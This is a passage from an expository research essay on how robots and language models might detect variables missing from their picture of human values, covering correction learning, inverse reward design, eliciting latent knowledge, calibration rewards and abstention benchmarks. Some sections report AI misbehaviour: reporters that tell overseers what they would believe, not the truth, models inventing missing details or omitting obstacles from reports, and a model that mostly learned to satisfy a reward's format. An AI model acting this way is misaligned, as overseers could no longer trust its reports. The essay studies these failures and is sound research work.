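Calculating all the joint probabilities takes too long while someone has a hand on the arm, so for pushes Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut. The robot works out the gentlest push, u\*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push, u. Then

estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push, k is the number of joints the person can act on, and λ is a constant for how much people mind the effort. With k = 7 and λ = 1, a push with a squared strength of 10 gives an estimate of 3.5 if the gentlest equivalent is 9, but only about 0.4 if it is 1. In the second case, the person pushed much harder than they needed to for the change that the robot noticed, so they probably wanted something else. The robot learns less from a push the less likely it is that its features explain it.

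Twelve people tested the method on a seven-jointed robot arm that carried a cup to a table. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The researchers showed each participant the faulty and correct movements, then asked them to fix the fault by pushing the arm. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Each participant did all four tasks with both the new method and an ordinary learner that treated every push as reliable.

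The new method kept the robot's movements significantly closer to the correct ones when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001). It made no detectable difference when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did not seem to stop the robot from learning. Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding them. These ratings fit a robot that had stopped drawing wrong conclusions but had not learned what people wanted. The robot also never told participants that it lacked a feature. The experiment shows that the signal exists, but a robot that responds to it by ignoring people discards its best evidence of a missing variable.

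In the 2020 paper, twelve people also guided the arm through a whole movement from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the arm away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β with the right goal. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low under every goal.

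The method did worse when people did this from a different starting position. Some of their movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. It had used a variable it knew to explain movements caused by one it lacked. Other participants took a path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. The robot could therefore detect the missing variable only because people had moved in different ways.

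The opposite error also occurred. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually, but the best motion under the robot's formula was to lower it to the table at once and keep it there. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature.

### Learning the missing feature

The robot can infer from a low β that something may be missing, but it still has to find out what. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person for "feature traces" when β falls below a threshold. If the person wants the cup kept away from a laptop, they start with the robot's arm directly above the laptop and move it outward until the distance seems comfortable.

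The robot assumes that the unknown feature decreases along the way, so each pair of positions gives a comparison, and a path with 21 recorded positions gives 210 of them. A small neural network φ learns to give the earlier position, s, a higher value than the later one, s′, using the formula

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The formula allows for some mistakes by the person. The robot then adds φ to its features, goes back to the push it couldn't explain and learns from it. In tests on a real robot arm and in a simulated user study, goals learned this way generalized better than goals learned from whole demonstrations and needed less human input.

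The person never has to name the variable, which could be useful beyond robotics. Someone who can't say what is wrong with a set of medical decisions may still be able to rank them from worse to better. But the person has to recognize when the feature is stronger or weaker, and the feature has to depend on something the robot records. Here, the robot recorded the positions of its joints and nearby objects and the orientation of its hand. If someone had pushed the cup away because the coffee was too hot, the robot could not have learned about temperature from any number of traces.

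### Naming what the teacher neglected

A more recent paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), deals with variables that the robot already has but that people neglect while teaching. It gives each candidate feature its own β, which measures how carefully the person attended to that feature. A feature that someone is controlling varies little from one demonstration to the next. Suppose the person keeps the cup upright in every demonstration but moves it past the laptop at distances of 10, 60 and 35 centimeters. Either they don't care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they were too busy keeping the cup upright to control the distance. The robot compares this variation with what it has seen in simulations, says that it is unsure about the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take the distance into account.

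In a study with twelve people, demonstrations people gave after the robot named the neglected feature improved what it learned by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available movements. New demonstrations made it worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot's own attempt. The effects are small, and part of the advantage came from giving more weight to the feature people had just heard about. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could find a neglected feature itself.

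A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot discards what it thought it had learned about the neglected features and asks people to choose between movements that differ on them. In simulations, this recovered the true goal 13.0% better than a standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In another twelve-person study, both the better-chosen questions and an explanation of what to look at improved learning. But in simulations with only one neglected feature, the explained questions helped at first and then began to hurt, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritize the feature the robot had named. A flag could also draw so much attention to one possible gap that people forget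 the rest of the judgment.

Both methods need the list of candidate features in advance, so strictly speaking, neither can find a missing variable. A language model could lengthen the list, but in the first of these papers, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to shorten it. They gave it eight features, four of which concerned irrelevant objects such as an apple and a fork, and asked which ones a typical person would consider necessary. This deals with Soares's worry about wind and elevation, but it would also remove any variable whose importance typical people haven't recognized. Another model that had learned from much the same writing would probably remove it too.

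### Caution without the variable

A system can sometimes avoid harm without identifying the missing variable, by staying close to cases that people have already approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and covers far fewer numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" covers fewer still, but a system using it could never accept anything new.

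The same approach could help a machine make a safe burrito. If its trainers label a burrito containing botulinum toxin as bad, the machine may learn to avoid that toxin but not ricin or radioactive iodine. Under a conservative concept, a new burrito has to resemble the good examples, none of which contained poison, so the trainers don't have to think of every poison in advance. The machine would also use familiar methods where possible, such as buying ingredients from a store. If an unfamiliar step seemed necessary, it could flag the step for someone to check.

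A commenter asks whether this differs from heavily penalizing a classifier for wrongly accepting things. It does when a variable is missing, because the penalty applies only to mistakes on labeled examples, and trainers who have never heard of ricin will not supply examples of burritos with ricin labeled as bad.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply similar caution to goals that a designer writes down, treating them as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations used for training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the underlying assumption that designers tend to choose goals that produce the behavior they want in the training environment. If something never appears in that environment, the written goal is almost no evidence of what the designer wants regarding it.

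In one test, a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map has no lava, but the test map does. In a made-up numerical example, the robot loses 1 point per step, the safe route takes six steps, and a shortcut across one square of lava takes four. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 points. The shortcut scores −4 on average and the safe route −6, so a robot that maximizes its expected score walks into the lava. A risk-averse robot compares the worst cases, −14 and −6, and takes the safe route. According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the robot can consider the worst case for each state or for the whole route, or compare each state with a familiar baseline.

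In the harder versions of the test, the robot had no feature for lava, only raw observations, and it still avoided the lava because it looked unlike anything in training. This comes closer to handling a missing variable than anything the robot arm did. But the robot would avoid a new footbridge just as readily. It would be more useful if it reported the unfamiliar squares so that Alice could tell it which were dangerous.

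### Variables that no one knows to care about

Alice can answer because she knows about lava, just as the woman pushing the arm knew that it was too close. β falls only when people act on something that the robot can't represent. A robot that fetched milk for a cook in 1800 would have seen the cook accept milk that smelled fresh and reject milk that smelled sour. "Smells fresh" would have explained those choices almost perfectly, so β would have been high. Soares's system might have asked whether anything else about the milk mattered, but the cook didn't know about microbes and so could not have mentioned them.

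*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a mathematical example that applies more directly to language models. A person evaluates four blocks of code and doesn't notice that one has a security vulnerability. At least two accounts of what the person values then fit the feedback exactly, and more feedback on the same four blocks couldn't distinguish between them. If the person had noticed the vulnerability, there would have been no ambiguity. The paper also shows that a system can sometimes recover the right values despite such mistakes if it knows what the person believes about each block, including which features the person misses. That could help a model that knows more about security than its evaluators do, but a model that is missing the same variable as its evaluators can't correct for the omission.

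Conservative concepts and inverse reward design depend less on what people know, because an unfamiliar case can trigger them even if nobody sees anything wrong with it. But the case has to differ from familiar ones in some feature the system records. The infected milk in 1800 smelled like any other fresh milk and came from the usual cows, so neither method would have given the cook a reason to hesitate.

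## Whether a system can know where its concepts stop applying

Staying close to familiar cases helps only if a system can tell when it has moved too far from them. Ideally, it would learn a concept from ordinary cases and then work out where the concept stops applying. In 2022 a group of alignment researchers argued that no system could do this reliably after learning only from a narrow set of factual examples. The mirror-imaged dog example comes from the discussion of their argument. The argument also bears on how much a model has to know about human values before it can flag anything.

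### Reading answers from a predictor

The researchers were responding to a problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. If the plan would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, the footage will look fine, but the predictor may need to represent the swap to predict the footage correctly. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

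Language models also seem to represent more than their outputs show. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which simple probes of a model's internal state recovered correct answers when its output was wrong, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews similar evidence.

People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge themselves. A reporter that translates what the predictor represents will do well on these cases, but so will one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give different answers only when a plan would fool people. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. If the evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn to predict,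 a fully capable system will always learn to give the answers the evaluators would approve, including the mistaken ones.

Even an honest reporter can share only what the predictor represents. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC wants to use ELK when a model understands something that its overseers do not. ELK would not help a vet and a model that both lacked the concept of handedness.

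A system might also leave people's concepts as they were. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that knows about viruses but whose overseers think bad air, or "miasma", causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because that is the overseers' word for whatever makes people fall ill together. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues don't require the AI to explain germs in either case. A flag would at least warn the overseers that their judgments about miasma might depend on something they had not discovered.

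### Extending a concept one case at a time

The researchers asked what would follow if someone had an automatic method for finding trustworthy reporters. The method starts with a factual yes-or-no question, a predictor whose internal state contains useful information about the answer, and correct answers to a finite number of easy cases. In the vault, the easy cases might be plans that operate only one machine. The reporter has to meet two requirements:

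- Safety: it never says yes when the true answer is no, although it may say no when the true answer is yes.
- Generalization: it says yes to at least one case that is not among the easy ones.

A reporter could easily meet either requirement alone, by always saying no or by answering at random. A method that always met both would allow the following procedure:

1. Train a reporter on the easy cases. It says yes to at least one new case, perhaps a plan that operates two machines.
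2. Since the reporter is safe, this answer must be right. Add the case to the easy ones, without asking a person to check it.
3. Train another predictor, using different sensor data if necessary, and find a reporter that says yes to at least one case outside the enlarged set.
4. Keep going, and say yes to a case whenever any of the reporters does. None of them ever says yes wrongly, so the whole collection doesn't either.

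If there is always another useful predictor to find, the procedure can stop only when every case that should get a yes gets one. The collection of predictors would then classify even plans that nobody understands, although people had answered questions only about plans that operate one machine.

The researchers found this hard to believe because of how people extend their concepts. One of them had been at a paragliding event where the organizers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without a local license. The organizers could reasonably have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose one that suited their goals. Miles (2022) had already concluded in *Robert Miles's Shortform* that a dataset of purely factual questions can't show how people would extend their concepts to very strange situations.

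The vault dataset excludes value judgments by design, so people say whether the diamond is in the vault but not whether a plan is good. To extend "in the vault" correctly to every strange case, a reporter would have to know what people want from a diamond, and the researchers couldn't see where it would have learned this. They argued that a reporter would need the same knowledge to stop applying the concept at the right point, because people have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals.

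The researchers looked for a formal proof of impossibility and did not find one, but they also did not show that the procedure would ever cover every case. A commenter described a classifier that can tell whether essays up to a certain length are about astrology. If a slightly longer essay ends in a blank space, the classifier can delete the space and judge what is left. Repeating this trick adds correct answers forever without improving the classifier's ability to recognize astrology. The researchers agreed that they might need a stronger requirement, such as answering a fixed share of the remaining cases each round. Answering 10% each round would leave about 0.5% of the cases after fifty rounds, but it is much harder to believe that any method could do this.

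### Whether the procedure creates information

Several commenters replied that computation cannot create information that is absent from the data. Suppose a learner assigns a 70% probability to "healthy" meaning only having sound organs, and 30% to it also meaning being able to live on ordinary food. Every animal in its data fits both meanings, so the data can't show which is right. The mirrored dog fits only the first, so the learner gives it a 70% chance of being healthy. If the learner adds the dog to its data as 70% likely to be healthy, its probabilities stay the same. If it adds the dog as healthy, it becomes certain of the first meaning without any new evidence.

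A perfectly safe reporter would never answer yes when it was only 70% sure, but a real one would sometimes be wrong. A commenter imagined a vault with twenty on-off switches, which allow about a million plans, half of them safe. A procedure that approved half a million plans one at a time, with one mistake in every 1,024, would make about 512 mistakes. The researchers suggested accepting a plan only if several reporters with different sensors agreed. If two reporters each wrongly accepted 1% of bad plans, and their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.01% of them. But a missing variable can make their errors coincide, as when a camera, a stethoscope and a thermometer all indicate that the mirrored dog is well.

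The researchers agreed that no procedure can get more out of the data than an ideal learner would, but said nobody knows how much information the easy cases contain. The procedure might just be a slow way of working out everything those cases imply. New sensors could also supply new facts, perhaps about the dog's digestion, but no sensor could measure what the paragliding organizers wanted a license to guarantee.

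### Two worlds with the same labels

One commenter suggested a simpler argument. Every easy case could have the same label in two possible worlds, while the right answer to some new case is yes in one world and no in the other. A reporter given only the easy cases can't distinguish the two worlds, so a safe reporter must not answer yes to the new case.

According to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener found in 2010 that a learner that must never be wrong does best by answering only when all the hypotheses that fit its data agree, as in the simplest version of KWIK learning. Such a learner can still judge cases it has not seen. If it knows that milk keeps overnight below some unknown temperature, and has seen milk keep at 6°C, it can safely say that milk will keep at 3°C. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*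 (2023) explains that for some kinds of hypotheses, the number of times the learner must decline to answer grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, provided that the cases all come from the same source.

A learner can therefore meet both of the researchers' requirements if the truth is among its hypotheses, but it can't extend its concept forever. All its remaining hypotheses already agree on any label it adds, so the label rules none of them out. To get further, the learner needs new information from outside. The researchers assumed that another useful predictor would always be available to provide it. A commenter thought this assumption too strong, and it does seem to be the weakest step in the argument.

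The learner's guarantee also depends on how it represents the cases. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) describes a method whose guarantees hold only for the current representation, so users have to recompute them if the representation changes. If the representation leaves out handedness, nothing in it will prompt the learner to abstain on the mirrored dog, just as nothing prompted the KWIK learner to ask about the infected milk.

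The researchers objected that the argument from two worlds would also rule out ordinary learning. Pictures labeled "cat" and "dog" always fit some other distinction too, but in practice classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs. This objection doesn't seem to work, because nobody expects an ordinary classifier to be right every time, and a flag doesn't need to be either, since it gives a probability. Another commenter suggested that a system's confidence could fall gradually as cases get further from its examples, and one of the researchers approved of this answer. The system would still need a way to measure how far a case is from its examples.

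### Out of distribution with respect to our values

Machine learning researchers call a case "out of distribution" if it is unlike the training data. A system should still judge the health of a dog in a position it has never seen. Mirror-imaging is also a simple geometric change, but it is fatal to the dog and harmless to a diamond. One of these researchers concluded that a system should look for cases that are "out of distribution with respect to our values." A purely geometric measure can't identify these cases, because the difference between the dog and the diamond depends on what people want from each.

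Designers could forbid mirror-imaging, with some needless caution about diamonds as the only drawback, but they would have to anticipate the danger of mirror-imaging and every other danger like it. They could also forbid all very sophisticated plans, but that would make their system less useful than its less cautious competitors.

A commenter proposed that the system look for features that have always gone together. If every pilot in its data had both a license and experience, or neither, the system could decline to judge a pilot with only one. But if the unlicensed pilots all happened to be named John, Sarah or Kelly, the system would also need a reason to treat experience as more relevant than names.

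That reason might come from the structure of the world if some concepts are more natural than others. To the extent that a concept is a natural latent, some of its limits may be evident from the concept itself, as with temperature in an unevenly heated gas, and a system could find these limits without knowing what anybody wanted. The commenter also mentioned programs that generate pictures of new faces and seem to have learned what counts as a face. Another commenter replied that such programs are usually less reliable at judging pictures than at making them. Some can give a high score to a picture that looks nothing like a face, as long as it contains little visual noise. Flagging depends on judging cases, so success at generating them is weak evidence that a model could flag well.

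Natural limits also don't always matter to people. Mirror-imaging the dog reverses the side its heart is on, the way its tail curls, and the handedness of its proteins. A system that knew only which features no longer occurred together as usual might report all three changes, although only the change in the proteins would make the dog starve.

### Answering "ambiguous"

A reporter might not need to extend a concept to every case. One commenter suggested that it could answer the easy cases and some hard but clear ones, and label the rest "ambiguous". A planner could then choose only plans with clearly good outcomes. For example, it could make sure nobody was burning in a volcano without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules was a person. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if it has become ambiguous whether people are healthy or happy, something has already gone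 wrong. They conclude that an AI can help people stay clearly safe and leave the harder questions to their future selves.

This seems a good policy for the chimpanzee or carbon-14, where the system can see that there is a question. It does not help a judge who has never heard of handedness, because the mirrored dog looks clearly healthy. The commenter acknowledged that a system might be unable to test whether a case is ambiguous. A planner could make this problem worse, because searching many plans for a clear yes will also find ones that the reporter confidently misjudges. *Is ELK enough?* discusses cases in which the diamond has an unambiguous location and the plan contains enough information to find it, but an honest reporter with a reasonable kind of predictor would say the diamond was in the vault regardless of where it was.

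Another commenter doubted that there is a single answer to what people would think if they knew all the facts, because their judgment could depend on how they learned them. Owners who read about chirality might judge the operation less harshly than owners who watched their dogs starve. A flag that gives the probability that people would change their minds should include how they would learn the missing fact whenever that could affect their judgment.

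### How much a flag needs to know about values

The researchers were right that a system needs some knowledge of values to know where a concept stops applying, but it needs less than it would to extend the concept correctly. To flag the foreign pilot's status, a model would have to know that the organizers cared about both the law and safety, but not which they would put first. To flag the mirrored dog, it would have to know that the owner wanted the dog to go on living and eating. Some mistakes about what people care about would also be tolerable, since they would usually lead to an unnecessary warning or a missed one.

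Language models already have much of this knowledge. The researchers asked how a system could have learned about values from a narrow dataset of factual answers. That premise describes language models poorly, at least where values are concerned, because they are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want from dogs, diamonds and licenses, and on many accounts of people revising a concept. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio describes variables that get their meaning from a piece of text, so a model could have one for any property that people can express in words.

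Training on text about values doesn't supply facts that no writer knew. A model trained on everything written in Vienna before 1847 would have learned how much people wanted mothers to survive childbirth, but it would probably still have classified going straight from an autopsy to a delivery as acceptable for a doctor.

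## Training language models to report and name missing knowledge

A model trained on text from before 1847 might not be able to name what was wrong with going straight from an autopsy to delivering a baby, but it could still give a probability that people would change their minds about the practice. Researchers have good methods for training models to state such probabilities honestly for questions with known answers. They have made much less progress on training models to name the knowledge they lack, and no established method trains models to do either for value concepts.

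### Rewarding an honest probability

In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to state how confident it was in its answers. They set the target confidence for each type of question to the model's own accuracy on that type, so if it got 70% of the questions right, the training examples gave a confidence of 70%.

Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning, especially for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out, a lucky guess then earns as much as real knowledge, and "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake, so the model learns to guess. In their method, RLCR, the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right, and the reward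 is

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the one in the Brier score.

Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right. The model loses (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong, so its average loss is 0.2 × (1 − q)² + 0.8 × q². The table compares this with a rule that uses the unsquared gap between q and y.

| Stated probability | Average loss, squared gap | Average loss, plain gap |
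|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The model does best under the squared rule by stating the true 20%, but under the plain rule by rounding it down to zero. In general, if the true chance is p and the model states q, the average squared loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The model controls only q, so it minimizes this loss by setting q equal to p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

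The reward also needs the separate y for a right answer. Without it, a model could give an answer certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and receive no penalty. With it, an honest model averages p², so it also has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for the squared rule but not for every proper rule. The logarithmic rule, for example, adds the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would then average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

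### How far the training carries over

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, math and science.

Their main measure was calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, found the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

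| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Calibration error, other sets | Area under the ROC curve, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on questions similar to those used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other question sets, it halved the untrained model's error, while training with the ordinary reward increased it. The remaining error of 0.21 on those sets is still large, equivalent to being right 55% of the time when claiming 76% confidence. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that contradicted each other.

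Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary reasoning model to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

Later work has refined what the model should estimate and when. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence twice. Before thinking, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and it is trained to match the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states while reasoning.

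Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on math problems. Both models had a calibration error below 0.03 on new math problems and between 0.03 and 0.11 on graduate-level science questions and trivia. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which the models got only about 5% right, the error rose to 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one. SimpleQA, where the training worked least well, is the closest of these tests to the situation that calls for a flag, because the models lacked most of the knowledge they needed.

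A model can also have low calibration error when its stated confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On the science questions, the smaller model's confidence was about right on average, but its area under the ROC curve, which measures this separation, was only 0.585. A rival method that Finlay and colleagues tested on math had a calibration error of 0.023 and an area of 0.508, close to what a model would get by stating the same confidence every time.

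A useful flag should also disappear once someone supplies the missing fact. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) train models to do something similar in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. Their example is a patient who has been tired for two months and seems short of iron, until more blood tests reveal celiac disease. Suppose a model diagnoses such patients correctly 90% of the time with the tests and 30% without them. If the two situations are equally common and the model states 60% confidence in both, it is perfectly calibrated but gives the doctor no reason to order the tests.

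SuffiCE gives the model the same problem with different parts of the evidence. The model answers each version many times, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its confidence on that version. Nobody tells the model which evidence is missing. On questions that need facts from three paragraphs, SuffiCE cut the Brier score of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.182 to 0.092. The model's confidence also followed changes in the evidence much more closely. The researchers made these versions by removing parts of a complete set of evidence, which nobody can do with a fact that has not been discovered.

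### Questions with something missing

A model that can estimate its chance of being right may still answer when it shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing questions to which a model should not give a definite answer. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but does not mention its weight. The weight is an unmeasured fact, and the model only has to ask for it.

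The models did fairly well on questions whose answers nobody knows, but struggled with missing details, false premises and matters of opinion. This may be because people have written a lot about which famous questions are open, so a model can repeat what it has read, whereas nobody has written about a detail like the weight of a particular owner's dog. One of the datasets consists of moral dilemmas, but a model can decline to settle a dilemma just because people disagree about it, without recognizing that any fact is missing.

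Larger models did little better than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on math and science, the subjects they had trained on. They often expressed doubt in their chain of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing details, probably partly because training rewarded only right answers.

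These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and two pairs are a small sample, so 24% is a poor guide to current models. Newer models can still leave out things they should report. In November 2026, OpenAI said that in two tests its new GPT-6.2 models failed more often to mention obstacles to their work.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model admits ignorance. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 concepts by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry," and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small, widely used models treated an invented concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on invented technical terms, where the rate rose from about 6% when asked whether a term existed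 to 42% when asked what it meant.

Many of these models could therefore tell that something was wrong but didn't mention it when the question took the concept for granted. Someone who asks whether the dog is healthy takes the concept of health for granted in the same way. A developer might get better flags by asking the model a separate question about each value judgment, such as whether the judgment relies on anything nobody has checked.

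An invented concept is still much easier to notice than a missing variable. The made-up term "entermolecule chemistry" stands out because it is unfamiliar. The microbes in milk were real but had no name, so a cook in 1800 who asked whether the milk was wholesome would have used only familiar words.

Some models avoid making things up by being cautious about everything. Jung and Gonen found that the models best at declining to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more often when the concepts were real. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, warn that training models to admit ignorance can make this excessive caution worse. Without changing the model, they use a sample of questions with known answers to choose an uncertainty cutoff, and the model answers only when its uncertainty is below it.

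This method gives a mathematical guarantee on the share of correct answers, but only if new questions are like the sample, meaning that any ordering of them all would have been equally likely. Judgments that a future discovery will overturn don't meet this condition, because nobody can yet put a correctly graded example of one in the sample.

### Why disagreement between models makes poor labels

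Training a model to flag value judgments requires labels showing which judgments to flag. One easy way to get them would be to ask several models for their judgments and label the ones on which they disagree. This would work only if the models were missing different knowledge.

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models from four families on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Each model answered each question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They counted a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's answers were right, and as known if at least three quarters were.

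The overlap in unknown facts between models from different families was between 0.75 and 0.91, measured for each pair as the number of facts unknown to both divided by the number unknown to at least one. The overlap in known facts, measured the same way, was only 0.16 to 0.61.

Part of this difference is due to chance, because each model lacked 67% to 93% of the facts, and two sets that large overlap a great deal even if they are random. If two models each lacked a random 85% of the facts, their unknown facts would overlap by 0.74 and their known facts by only 0.08. In the actual results, the known facts overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as expected by chance, and the unknown facts only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much. The paper's title is therefore right about the raw overlap but could mislead readers about the cause.

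The relevant measure for labeling is the raw overlap, because it determines how often one model can identify another's gap. When one model didn't know a fact, the probability that a model from another family didn't know it either was between 76% and 99%. These figures cover only open models and one subject area, but they give little reason to expect a second model to supply what the first one lacks.

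Two models that never learned where a poet was born will probably guess different towns, so disagreement can reveal shared ignorance about trivia. Value judgments often have only two or three possible verdicts, and models trained on the same writing will tend to give the same one. Several models trained only on text from before 1847 would probably all have answered that a doctor could go straight from an autopsy to a delivery, and labels based on disagreement would have marked that judgment as safe.

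The same labels would mark many cases in which no fact is missing. Models might disagree about whether to put down an old dog in pain even if they had all the facts about its illness. A model trained on these labels would learn to flag moral controversy and would miss cases where all the models lack the same knowledge.

A model's internal state may be a better source, at least for facts that someone can ask about. Aijaz and colleagues used the internal states of three of the models to predict, before the model wrote a word, whether it knew a fact, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.89 and 0.95. Longer reasoning filled few of the gaps. When gpt-oss-120B, the largest model, wrote about twenty times as much reasoning, the share of facts it knew in Arabic rose only from 11.5% to 16.1%.

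### Structured Ignorance Certificates

A probability alone does not tell the user where to look. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, trains a model to describe what it is missing. Instead of answering a question, the model fills in a certificate with four fields:

| Field | What the model should write | What the reward checks |
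|---|---|---|
| Missing intersection | a description of the gap between two areas of knowledge | only that the certificate has a valid format |
| Required concepts | the concepts needed from each area | how many there are, up to three |
| Retrieval query | a search that would help to fill the gap | word overlap with a reference list of concepts |
| Confidence of ignorance | a number from 0 to 1 | only that the certificate has a valid format |

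To make the training data, Sahoo collected questions from physics, biology, engineering, computer science, economics, medicine and law, which gives 21 pairs of fields. Qwen3-14B, an open model, then combined a question from one field with a question from another into a single new question that should require knowledge of both fields. This produced 7,347 usable questions from 7,404 attempts.

Sahoo then trained the same model by reinforcement learning for 500 steps, which took about nine hours on one processor. The reward for a validly formatted certificate is

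R = 0.5 × overlap + 0.3 × min(1, concepts / 3) + 0.2

and an invalid certificate gets 0. The overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing other words in between. A certificate that lists "science," "health" and "society" as its required concepts therefore scores 0.5, even if its search query has nothing to do with the question.

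On 735 questions held back from training, the model produced a valid certificate 99.46% of the time and nearly always listed at least four concepts. The average overlap was 0.178. The reward formula therefore gives about 0.58 per certificate, with only about 0.09 coming from the search query, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to meet the format requirements.

Sahoo also compared the trained model with the original on 100 of these questions, measuring word overlap with the reference concepts. The score rose from 0.0421 to 0.0436 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 27 questions improved. Sahoo reports this as a 3.6% improvement, but the absolute gain of 0.0015 is very small given that word overlap had the largest weight in the training reward.

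A further test measured how much a model's answers changed when someone reworded the question. A simple classifier used these changes to sort questions into three types: ones the model could answer, ones where it could recognize its ignorance, and ones where it could not recognize it. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On average, it gave the trained model's outputs a 38.9% chance of belonging to the last type. Sahoo takes this average as a sign that training had an effect, but compares it with the 33.3% expected from guessing rather than with the untrained model's figure.

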